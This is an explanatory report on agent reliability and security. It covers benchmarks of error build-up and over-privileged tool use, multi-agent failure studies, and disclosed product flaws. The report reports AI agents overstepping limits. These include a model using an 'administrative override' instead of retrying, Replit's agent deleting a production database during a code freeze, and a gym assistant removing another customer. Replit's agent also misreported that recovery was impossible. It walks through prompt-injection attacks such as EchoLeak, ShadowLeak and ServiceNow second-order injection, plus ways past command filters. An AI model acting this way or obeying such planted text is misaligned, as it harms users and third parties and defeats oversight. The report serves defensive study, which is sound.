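Researchers have mostly used separate experiments, with different models and tasks, to study how agents write data, choose permissions and delegate. The error rates from these experiments therefore do not show which of the three activities is the most dangerous.

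### Fifty edits at 99% accuracy

An agent with write access may make dozens of edits in one task. If each edit has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 50 edits are all right is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

In the other 39% of runs, the agent leaves at least one wrong entry. The average is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrong entries per run.

Real errors are often correlated. An assistant that misreads one American date will probably misread the next one from the same supplier. Suppose the 50 edits fall into five batches of ten, and each batch has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The average is still 0.5 wrong entries per run, but about 95% of runs (0.99⁵) have no errors and the other 5% have at least ten.

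One mistake can also cause others if the agent later relies on a record it got wrong. This does not change the 61% of runs with no mistakes, but the other 39% would end with more errors than the simple calculation predicts.

If a check catches 90% of wrong edits and someone corrects them, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per edit, and about 95% of 50-edit runs end without an error (0.999⁵⁰). If the check catches only half, 78% of runs do. A second copy of the same model may be a poor checker, because it could misread 05/11 in the same way. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of chains of agents, leaves out this kind of shared error and states that its results may not hold when failures are correlated.

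In that analysis, checking what an agent receives can stop an error inherited from an earlier step, but not one that the agent then makes itself. Even perfect checks of this kind would therefore leave some errors in the final output.

Being able to undo edits can stop mistakes from spreading, although it does not make them rarer. If someone reviews the records after every ten edits and restores any wrong entry, a mistake can affect at most nine later edits instead of 49.

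### Damage to documents over many edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. "Delegate" in the title means a person giving work to a model, and the experiment has no sub-agents. The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments built around real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

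Each task has a forward and a reverse instruction. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original file, so the researchers could score the result by comparing the two. They ran ten of these pairs in a row, making 20 edits, each starting from the output of the last.

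By the end, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average, and the three best had lost about a quarter. The table compares some of the measured scores, out of 100, with a prediction based on every pair of edits lowering the score by the same proportion as the first. For GPT 5.4, the prediction is 100 × 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 | Runs with a sudden loss of 10 points or more |
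|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 72% |

All five models did better than the prediction, probably because the damage was uneven. Models reproduced a document almost perfectly in some rounds and lost 10 to 30 points or more in others. These sudden losses account for about 80% of the total damage. An average that mixes intact documents with badly damaged ones falls more slowly than it would if every document lost the same share each time.

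A short trial is therefore a poor guide to a long task. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. An employee who checked the first few edits and found no errors would have little reason to expect a serious one later.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. An altered figure is likely to be harder to spot than a missing section, since the document still looks complete. Asking another model to compare the original and edited versions may not help much. Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than 25% of the variation in the team's own scores.

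In the main experiment, models wrote out each edited document in full. The researchers also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which might have let them change only the relevant lines. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The software around the models was basic, and better software might reverse this result.

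The models damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The damage also varied by type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 did almost no damage to Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The test is harsher than most office work because nobody reviews the document between edits or restores an earlier version. Laban told IT Brew, in *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?*, that the errors come from a deliberate stress test and "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". Models are improving quickly. GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Newer models are now available and may well score higher.

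### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent can also complete a task correctly but use more authority than it needs. The June 2026 paper *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measures this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, databases and healthcare. Each task comes with three tools that have limited permissions and three that have broader ones, and any of the six could do the job alone.

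The first call to each limited tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call works. The agent has five turns. It counts as over-privileged if it uses a broader tool while it still has a limited one left to try.

In one example, a user asks a small model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The model tries the normal enrolment tool and gets a message that the service is briefly unavailable and to retry. Instead of retrying, it uses an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules. The student gets the place, and the model tells the user that it used an "administrative override".

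The rates varied widely among the 11 models in the main test. The overall figures in the table below combine the published rates for five types of risk. The table also gives separate rates for two of these types: using administrator-level access, and affecting more people or systems than the task required.

| Model | Overall | Administrator-level access | Wider effects than necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
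| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |

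Temporary failures caused most of GPT-5.2's lapses. It chose a broader tool first in only 5 of the 544 tasks. In 13 it did so after one limited tool failed, and in 35 after two failed, although a third limited tool was still available. So 48 of its 53 lapses (91%) followed an error message. A company that tested this model only while all its systems were working would probably miss most of these lapses.

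The benchmark probably overstates how often agents do this on an ordinary day, because every limited tool fails at first. It is more relevant to outages, when staff may be too busy to watch the agents. The tools were simulated, so the benchmark does not measure how much damage the extra authority would cause.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8% of requests on a separate safety test, up from 21.6%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is unsurprising because a task such as enrolling a student is not a harmful request. Training aimed at tool choice cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

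ToolPrivBench does not test shared credentials, but an unnecessarily broad tool can do more when its credential grants broader access, as the finance account does in version 3 of the invoice assistant.

### How errors grow in teams of agents

Adding agents gives a system more chances to make mistakes and to catch them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and running a computer from the command line. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget.

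The study is known for finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. These figures do not mean that teams fail 17 or four times as often. They are estimates, from the record of each run, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The share of tasks that each arrangement completed gives a much less dramatic picture:

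| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Amplification in the record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with answers joined unchecked | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with sub-agents that also talk to each other | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

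The third column divides each arrangement's failure rate by the single agent's. For independent agents, the ratio is 63.0% ÷ 53.4% ≈ 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the range at about 1.1–1.3, slightly above what their average completion rates imply. By either calculation, delegating to sub-agents under an orchestrator made little difference to the average failure rate.

The results behind that average differed widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent completed 34.9% of tasks and an orchestrator with sub-agents completed 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, completion fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with an orchestrator and 17.0% with independent agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials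 and craft the object in three turns, while a team spent much of its budget on messages about work that did not need dividing.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent completed more than about 45% of tasks. This result held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. It suggests that delegation will reduce errors on fewer tasks as models improve, though results might differ if a team had a larger budget than a single agent.

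### Three sources of error in delegation

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. Their dataset has since grown to 1,642 recorded runs. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of results. Newer models have replaced the ones they used. The classification also has no single-agent baseline, so it does not show how many of these failures delegation caused, since a single agent can also fail to check its work.

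For version 4 of the invoice assistant, lost context, unverified results and unclear responsibility each need a different remedy.

**Lost context** means that an agent lacks a fact that another part of the system had, as when the payment agent receives "5 November" without the invoice. Delegation does not always cause this. The coding agents that Wang and Mannby tested made no errors when they delegated the reading of genuine records, but the questions had short factual answers, which are easy to pass on.

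An orchestrator can reduce this kind of error. Kim and colleagues found that single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for orchestrators with sub-agents. The orchestrator apparently helped by combining the separate findings, which it can do only if the sub-agents report the relevant facts. Teams with strong sub-agents and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weaker sub-agents, so saving money by using the cheapest model for the reading may worsen the results.

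When one agent accepts another's **unverified results**, it also accepts any errors in them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which agents worked in sequence. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Agents that delegate may also do less checking themselves. In one of Wang and Mannby's tests with forged documents, Claude Code's orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns of tool use when it searched the folder itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Some of that drop comes from the work it handed over, and the experiment does not show whether an extra check would have prevented the errors.

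Repetition can make an agent more likely to adopt an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many other agents adopted it. When the agents were arranged in a chain, the error spread from one to the next. In the paper's model, an agent that receives messages from several others has another chance of adopting the error each time one of them repeats it. For example, if three agents each have an independent 20% chance of passing on the error, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

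A second agent can also catch errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers. Teams without such checks made 4.6% more errors than single agents. However, orchestrators with sub-agents completed no more tasks overall than single agents, so fewer factual errors did not always lead to a better result. The gain was clearer in one system studied by Cemri and colleagues, where adding a check against the original goal raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points.

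Review by other agents can also remove correct answers. In another of the forecasting cases, one agent held a correct minority view but abandoned it after the others criticized it. A reviewer that compares a payment with the original invoice should be more reliable than one that only checks whether the other agents agree.

**Unclear responsibility** arises when no agent, or more than one, has a particular job. The invoice assistant might leave the check for duplicate invoices to the payment agent, while the payment agent treats the invoices it receives as already checked. The company then pays twice, even though both agents followed their instructions. Clearer descriptions of each agent's role raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points in Cemri and colleagues' tests.

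Kim and colleagues recorded failures in which agents clashed over who does what, misread messages or worked from different versions of the facts. These failures occurred in 1.8% of cases with a simple orchestrator and rose to 12.4% when sub-agents could also talk to each other.

Failures are often hard to assign to only one of these sources. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run because the causes interact. In the American invoice case, the assistant left out the original date, the payment agent did not ask for it, and nobody had told either to check.

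## Flaws found in products on the market

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in products that companies were already using. Usually they report a flaw privately, the supplier fixes it, and one or both publish an account. These accounts show that attacks can get past the safeguards in real products, whereas the organisers of the public competition had switched such safeguards off.

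### Assistants that leaked while only reading

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal this information by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question later. The attack had four steps, as Ravia explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025):

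1. The attacker sends an email that seems to address a human colleague and never mentions AI. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee asks Copilot about, for example, the rules on parental leave. Copilot searches for relevant material and picks up the attacker's email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the researchers repeated their instructions under headings for many common workplace topics.
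3. The email tells Copilot to find the most sensitive information in front of it and put it in the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed those in a less common format.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one of these is a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch other addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server, which receives the information as part of the address.

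Copilot also normally cites its sources, so the email contained an instruction not to cite it. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot had no tool for sending emails. An administrator who checked its tools for an outbound channel would have found none, because the channel was in the window that displayed the answer. Copilot already read private data and outsiders' emails, so this channel completed the lethal trifecta. An attacker could take anything Copilot had gathered for the conversation but could not change or delete a file.

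Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, has the ratings behind both scores. Microsoft and the database agreed on how easy the attack was and that it seriously damaged confidentiality. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity, and judged that the damage extended beyond the faulty component to other parts of the system. The standard formula adds a number for ease of attack to a number for damage, and multiplies the total by 1.08 if the damage extends in this way:

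- National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

The two scores are for the same leak, and most of the gap between them comes from whether Copilot and the data it reads are counted as one system. Even without the loss of integrity, Microsoft's score would have been 8.6.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers did not need to act. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, but only the researchers who found the flaw are known to have carried it out. Microsoft found no affected customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation as "none".

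The security company Radware found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers material for up to half an hour and then writes a report. *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker's email contained instructions that a person would not notice, such as white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from a genuine message. It then sent them to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them.

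In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data out, so the attack had to get around the browser's list of approved sites. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent it, so the user's company could not see or block the request with its own network defences, and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Radware also found no similar limit on which addresses the agent could open.

ShadowLeak was harder to develop in one respect, because the agent had to open the address itself instead of only including it in an answer. The agent refused Radware's first requests, including one disguised as coming from the user. The researchers made progress by studying the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, much as IterInject used a record of earlier attempts. In their final email, they claimed official authority, blamed failures on a poor connection and presented the encoding of the stolen details as a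 security measure. Radware reports that this version worked every time in repeated tests, but does not give the number of tests.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but expects the same method to work through other sources users can connect, such as Google Drive and Outlook.

### Read-only modes that allowed writing

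Researchers found three products in which an attacker could bypass the read-only protections. Companies that rely on a read-only agent may therefore risk unwanted changes as well as leaks.

Anthropic released an example MCP server in November 2024 that lets an agent query PostgreSQL databases. The server ran each query in a read-only transaction, which blocks changes until it ends. However, the server accepted several commands in one request, so the first could end the transaction and the rest could change data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how an attacker could use this to delete every table in a database. Someone chatting with a customer-service agent could ask it to run the commands, without hiding them in a document.

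A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release. A Datadog engineer independently found and reported it in April 2025, along with a fix. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fix within days. Anthropic corrected its source code in May and archived the project, but had not added the fix to the version people download. In August, that version still had about 21,000 downloads a week from one site. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so this figure does not measure how many companies were at risk.

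Amazon's PostgreSQL server for MCP used a list of forbidden inputs to block writes. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a 4 September bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that the list was incomplete and that an attacker could change data despite the read-only limit. An attacker without an account could do this by planting database commands in material that a legitimate user's agent would process.

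Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a more serious result of the same weak check. In the server's default read-only mode, a planted command could make PostgreSQL start other programs on the database's host computer. This affected only customer-managed databases where the agent's database account had administrator rights or permission to run programs. In those cases, an attacker could do far more through the "read-only" agent than through an agent with a tool for editing supplier records. Amazon fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7.

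The third product was Claude Code. It normally asks the developer before running a command, but to avoid constant interruptions it skipped this step for commands that usually only read, such as one that sorts lines of text. Claude Code compared each command with text patterns that were meant to exclude dangerous uses. The security engineer RyotaK noticed that it had run a command without asking and, as RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, reports, found eight ways to get past the patterns:

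- In three cases, the patterns missed an option that let a supposedly harmless command start another program or write to a file.
- In one case, the patterns blocked the full name of an option, but the command also accepted a shortened name.
- One text-processing command had a built-in feature for running other commands, which the patterns did not cover.
- In two cases, Claude Code and the command-line program disagreed about which words were options and which were instructions.
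- In the last case, the command line assembled a forbidden instruction from pieces that each looked acceptable.

Any of these flaws in Claude Code could let an attacker run commands on the developer's computer without approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, notes that a reliable attack required untrusted material in the agent's context. Coding agents often read such material. In version 1.0.93, Anthropic fixed the flaws by listing the command uses that Claude Code could run without asking, instead of those it had to block.

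A list of permitted commands is safer because Claude Code will ask for confirmation of any use that its developers did not foresee. But such a list can still permit too much. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code, where an overly broad list of safe commands let an attacker read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

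### Why the text of a command is a poor test

The flaws in Amazon's server and Claude Code have the same cause. One program examined the text of a command to predict what it would do, and a different program ran it. The first program had to handle every option, abbreviation and special feature exactly as the second did, because an attacker could exploit any difference between them.

Anthropic's PostgreSQL server did not examine the query's text. It relied on a read-only transaction, which the query could end. In all three products, the account that ran the command could have permission to make changes, so an attack that got past the first check could succeed.

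Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, are harder to use with agents. As Datadog Security Labs points out, companies often want agents to answer questions nobody anticipated, so the agents have to write their own queries.

AWS therefore recommends a separate database account with only the permissions the agent needs. For a read-only agent, the account should only be able to connect and read the relevant tables. If version 1 of the invoice assistant also looked up suppliers in the database through such an account, PostgreSQL would reject a change to their bank details however an attacker worded the command. The company could keep the text check as a second layer of protection.

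A restricted account also has limits:

- **It may not protect other users of the same connection.** Datadog Security Labs found that a query to Anthropic's server could set a time limit of one millisecond on a shared connection. Later queries from other users would then fail if they took longer, until the server replaced the connection. No data changed, but people could not use it. The repaired version accepts only one command per request and closes the connection afterwards.
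- **It does not stop leaks.** An attacker may still get data out of the tables that the agent can read.
- **It does not suit every job.** A coding agent has to edit files, so its account cannot be read-only. The developer can restrict which files it may change, but those files may themselves contain code that runs later.

### A secret shared by every customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage IT support and other internal requests. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could impersonate any user of a customer's ServiceNow system and give orders to its agents. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher. It combined two mistakes in how outside programs connected to ServiceNow:

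- The programs identified themselves with a secret key, but ServiceNow had given the same key to every customer.
- ServiceNow then matched the person using the program to an account by email address alone, without asking for a password or any other proof.

An attacker who knew the key and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator. All of ServiceNow's customers had the same key, whereas the finance account in version 3 of the invoice assistant is shared only by users within one company.

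According to AppOmni, the impersonation would have been a fairly minor risk without the agents. An attacker could send messages to support staff in an administrator's name, but ServiceNow sent the replies elsewhere, so the attacker could not hold a conversation. The agents made the flaw much more serious because they could act on a message without replying to it. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. Aaron Costello, the researcher who found the flaw, told this agent to create a user and make it an administrator. He then used the normal password reset to log in.

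The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see these questions but could predict when they would come, so he waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. Human approval failed because the system misidentified the attacker as the administrator and asked him to confirm the changes.

The attack did not need a prompt injection. The agent followed instructions that appeared to come from an authorised user, so training it to ignore instructions in documents would not have helped. Since ServiceNow treated the attacker as the administrator, its logs would probably have recorded the attacker's actions as the administrator's.

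ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts within a week of AppOmni's report by replacing the key and removing the powerful agent. It also sent updates to customers who run the software themselves. AppOmni warns that customers may have made the same mistakes in agents and connections they built, and these changes would not correct those mistakes. When the flaw became public in January 2026, Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known attacks using it.

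### Borrowing another agent's powers

Costello had already found a way to exploit delegation in ServiceNow, which he called second-order prompt injection. In an account of the test, AppOmni describes an ordinary user who could create support tickets but could not read other people's. The user planted instructions in a ticket, and the attack then worked like this:

1. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent could read tickets and summarise them.
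2. The planted text told the agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, and to find other agents if it could not do so itself.
3. ServiceNow's orchestrator found a second agent that could read and change records.
4. The second agent worked with the administrator's permissions, so it could open the confidential ticket and copy its contents.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read them.

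ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. The attack closely matches the hypothetical path that Surapani and colleagues traced, in which a read-only task ends with another agent making a change. It also used a write to steal confidential text, which never left the company's ServiceNow system, so a check on outgoing internet traffic would not have detected the theft. In other tests, Costello made agents give a user administrator rights and send records out by email.

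ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation instead of changing the product. Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was "expected" under certain default settings. A customer's agents deployed in the same place automatically joined one team, where they could find and recruit each other.

Customers can reduce the risk by putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring approval before a tool changes records or sends email. Approval should work better here than it did against the impersonation flaw, because a real administrator who had asked for one ticket to be categorised could notice a request to copy a different ticket.

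One agent can also gain power through another without exchanging messages with it. Many software developers use two coding agents on the same files. After researchers showed that a hijacked agent could loosen its own security settings, some suppliers made their agents ask permission before changing them. In September 2025, Johann Rehberger showed that one agent could still change another's settings. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack in which planted text hijacks the coding agent GitHub Copilot. Copilot then adds a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, another coding agent. The next time the developer uses Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

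This attack depends on write access and a shared account. Both agents work under the developer's login, so the computer treats Copilot's change to Claude Code's settings the same as a change by the developer. Giving each agent its own account, with no access to the other's settings, would block this attack.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to fix immediately. Six months later, Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that the technique still worked, even though agents had become better at protecting their own settings.

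Agents may also delegate work to agents that belong to someone else. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack called agent session smuggling. The attack uses Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different organisations exchange messages and remember earlier parts of the conversation. In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that an attacker controlled. Before sending the news, the research agent asked a series of seemingly harmless follow-up questions. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.

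In a second demonstration, the research agent sent extra instructions along with its work, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary. Unlike a hostile document, a hostile agent can adjust its next message to the victim's last reply.

This is weaker evidence about products than the other cases. Unit 42 built both agents for the demonstration, found no flaw in the protocol and had not seen the attack used. The demonstration resembles the laboratory attacks on agent teams in this respect. An attacker would first have to get someone's agent to connect to the hostile one. Unit 42 recommends that people approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification.

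### What each flaw gave an attacker

The table compares the flaws by what an attacker could gain and what the attack required.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | What the attack required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Steal data that Copilot had gathered | An email, and a later question from the employee | Microsoft fixed it |
| ShadowLeak | Steal data from a user's inbox | An email, and a later research request from the user | OpenAI fixed it |
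| Anthropic's PostgreSQL server | Change or delete data | A way to pass commands to the agent, and an account that can write | Anthropic corrected the source code but not the downloadable version |
| Amazon's PostgreSQL server | Change data, or run programs on the host computer in some set-ups | Planted commands, and an account with the necessary permissions | Amazon fixed it |
| Claude Code's read-only check | Run commands on a developer's computer | Planted text in the agent's context | Anthropic fixed it |
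| ServiceNow impersonation | Act as any user, including an administrator | The common key and the user's email address | ServiceNow fixed it |
| ServiceNow second-order injection | Read and change records with another user's permissions | A low-level account, and a privileged user who runs an agent | ServiceNow clarified its documentation |
| Cross-agent escalation | Run code through a second agent | Control of the first agent, and a developer who uses both | Microsoft made no immediate fix |
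| Agent session smuggling | Steal a conversation or make a purchase | Control of an agent that the victim's agent consults | Not a product flaw |

The two read-only assistants exposed private information but gave an attacker no way to change it. The failed read-only modes also threatened integrity and availability, and the damage depended mainly on the underlying account's permissions. In ServiceNow, attackers could use someone else's permissions, so limiting the attackers' own accounts would not have protected the company.

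Severity scores can hide these differences. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) shows that ServiceNow scored its impersonation flaw at 9.3, the same score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. But ServiceNow used a newer version of the scoring system, so the scores are not directly comparable. The National Vulnerability Database scored both flaws with the older version and gave the ServiceNow flaw 9.8 and EchoLeak 7.5. It rated the effect on confidentiality as high for both, but the effects on integrity and availability as high only for the ServiceNow flaw.

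The flaws also differ in what remains after a fix. Microsoft's fix prevented any further theft of data through EchoLeak. But if an attacker had used the ServiceNow flaw to create an administrator account, replacing the key would not have removed that account. The company would have had to find and delete it, and check what else the attacker had changed.

### How often attackers use such flaws

These reports describe what researchers managed to do under conditions they chose, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers use such flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates evidence into controlled demonstrations, weaknesses in real systems and confirmed incidents. The session smuggling test is a controlled demonstration, and the other cases are weaknesses in real systems. None of these reports documents an incident with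 a victim.

The absence of known attacks is only moderately reassuring. CISA recorded "none" for EchoLeak three days after the flaw became public, and for the ServiceNow impersonation flaw after two days. Both suppliers had already fixed the systems they hosted, so there was little opportunity for later attacks there. It is harder to tell whether anyone used the flaws before the repairs, because an EchoLeak attack could hide the email that started it, and ShadowLeak sent data out where the victim's company could not see it. Microsoft and OpenAI could search their own records, but outsiders cannot judge how complete those searches would be.

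Predictions of exploitation can also be misleading. GCVE's record for EchoLeak includes a statistical model's estimate of the chance that attackers will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier.

Counting published flaws would not give a reliable rate either. RyotaK's eight ways around Claude Code's check share one catalogue number, while Amazon's weak check has two. A supplier that regards a behaviour as intended, as ServiceNow did with second-order injection, may not list it as a flaw. Researchers also tend to examine popular products, and some have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Aim, Radware, AppOmni and Palo Alto Networks use their reports to promote products that protect agents. Their demonstrations can still be sound, and Microsoft,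 OpenAI and ServiceNow made repairs in response. But to estimate its chance of being attacked, a company would need the number of attempts against comparable agents, including failed ones, and none of these reports provides it.

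## Incidents in live systems

The reports of product flaws document no victims. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what agents, or people who stole an agent's credentials, have done in systems that others relied on. The same questions apply to each incident: what the agent could change, whose credential it used, whether it delegated work, whether an attacker was involved, what damage followed, how much people recovered, and whether a read-only agent could have caused the damage.

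Only one of the six involved an attacker. In the other five, the agent was working on a task that somebody had given it.

### A deleted database and a lost place in a queue

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by SFist (2025) that an agent working "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Programmers normally test changes on a development database, where mistakes do little harm, and keep real users' data in a separate production database.

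The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every change before making it. Both limits were only instructions to the model. The agent still had access to the production database, which carried out the deletion like any other permitted command. Similarly, if the employee told version 2 of the invoice assistant to leave the supplier records alone for a week but the company did not withdraw its write scope, the assistant could still change them.

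The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. A read-only agent could not have deleted the database, but it could have given the same bad advice.

Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Improving rollback mattered because restoring a database with the existing system could also undo legitimate work. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reversed the user's own edits as well as the agent's.

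When Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what happened, and this one had already been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data. Masad's explanation is more useful because the agent could not have deleted live data without access to it, whatever triggered the attempt.

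A smaller incident harmed someone who was not using the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a case, reported by ABC News in August 2026, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved either step. A read-only assistant could have told the user that the class was full, and the other customer would have kept their place.

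### Data theft with a chat agent's tokens

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for marketing and sales, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts with services such as Salesforce, where many companies store customer records. Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE.

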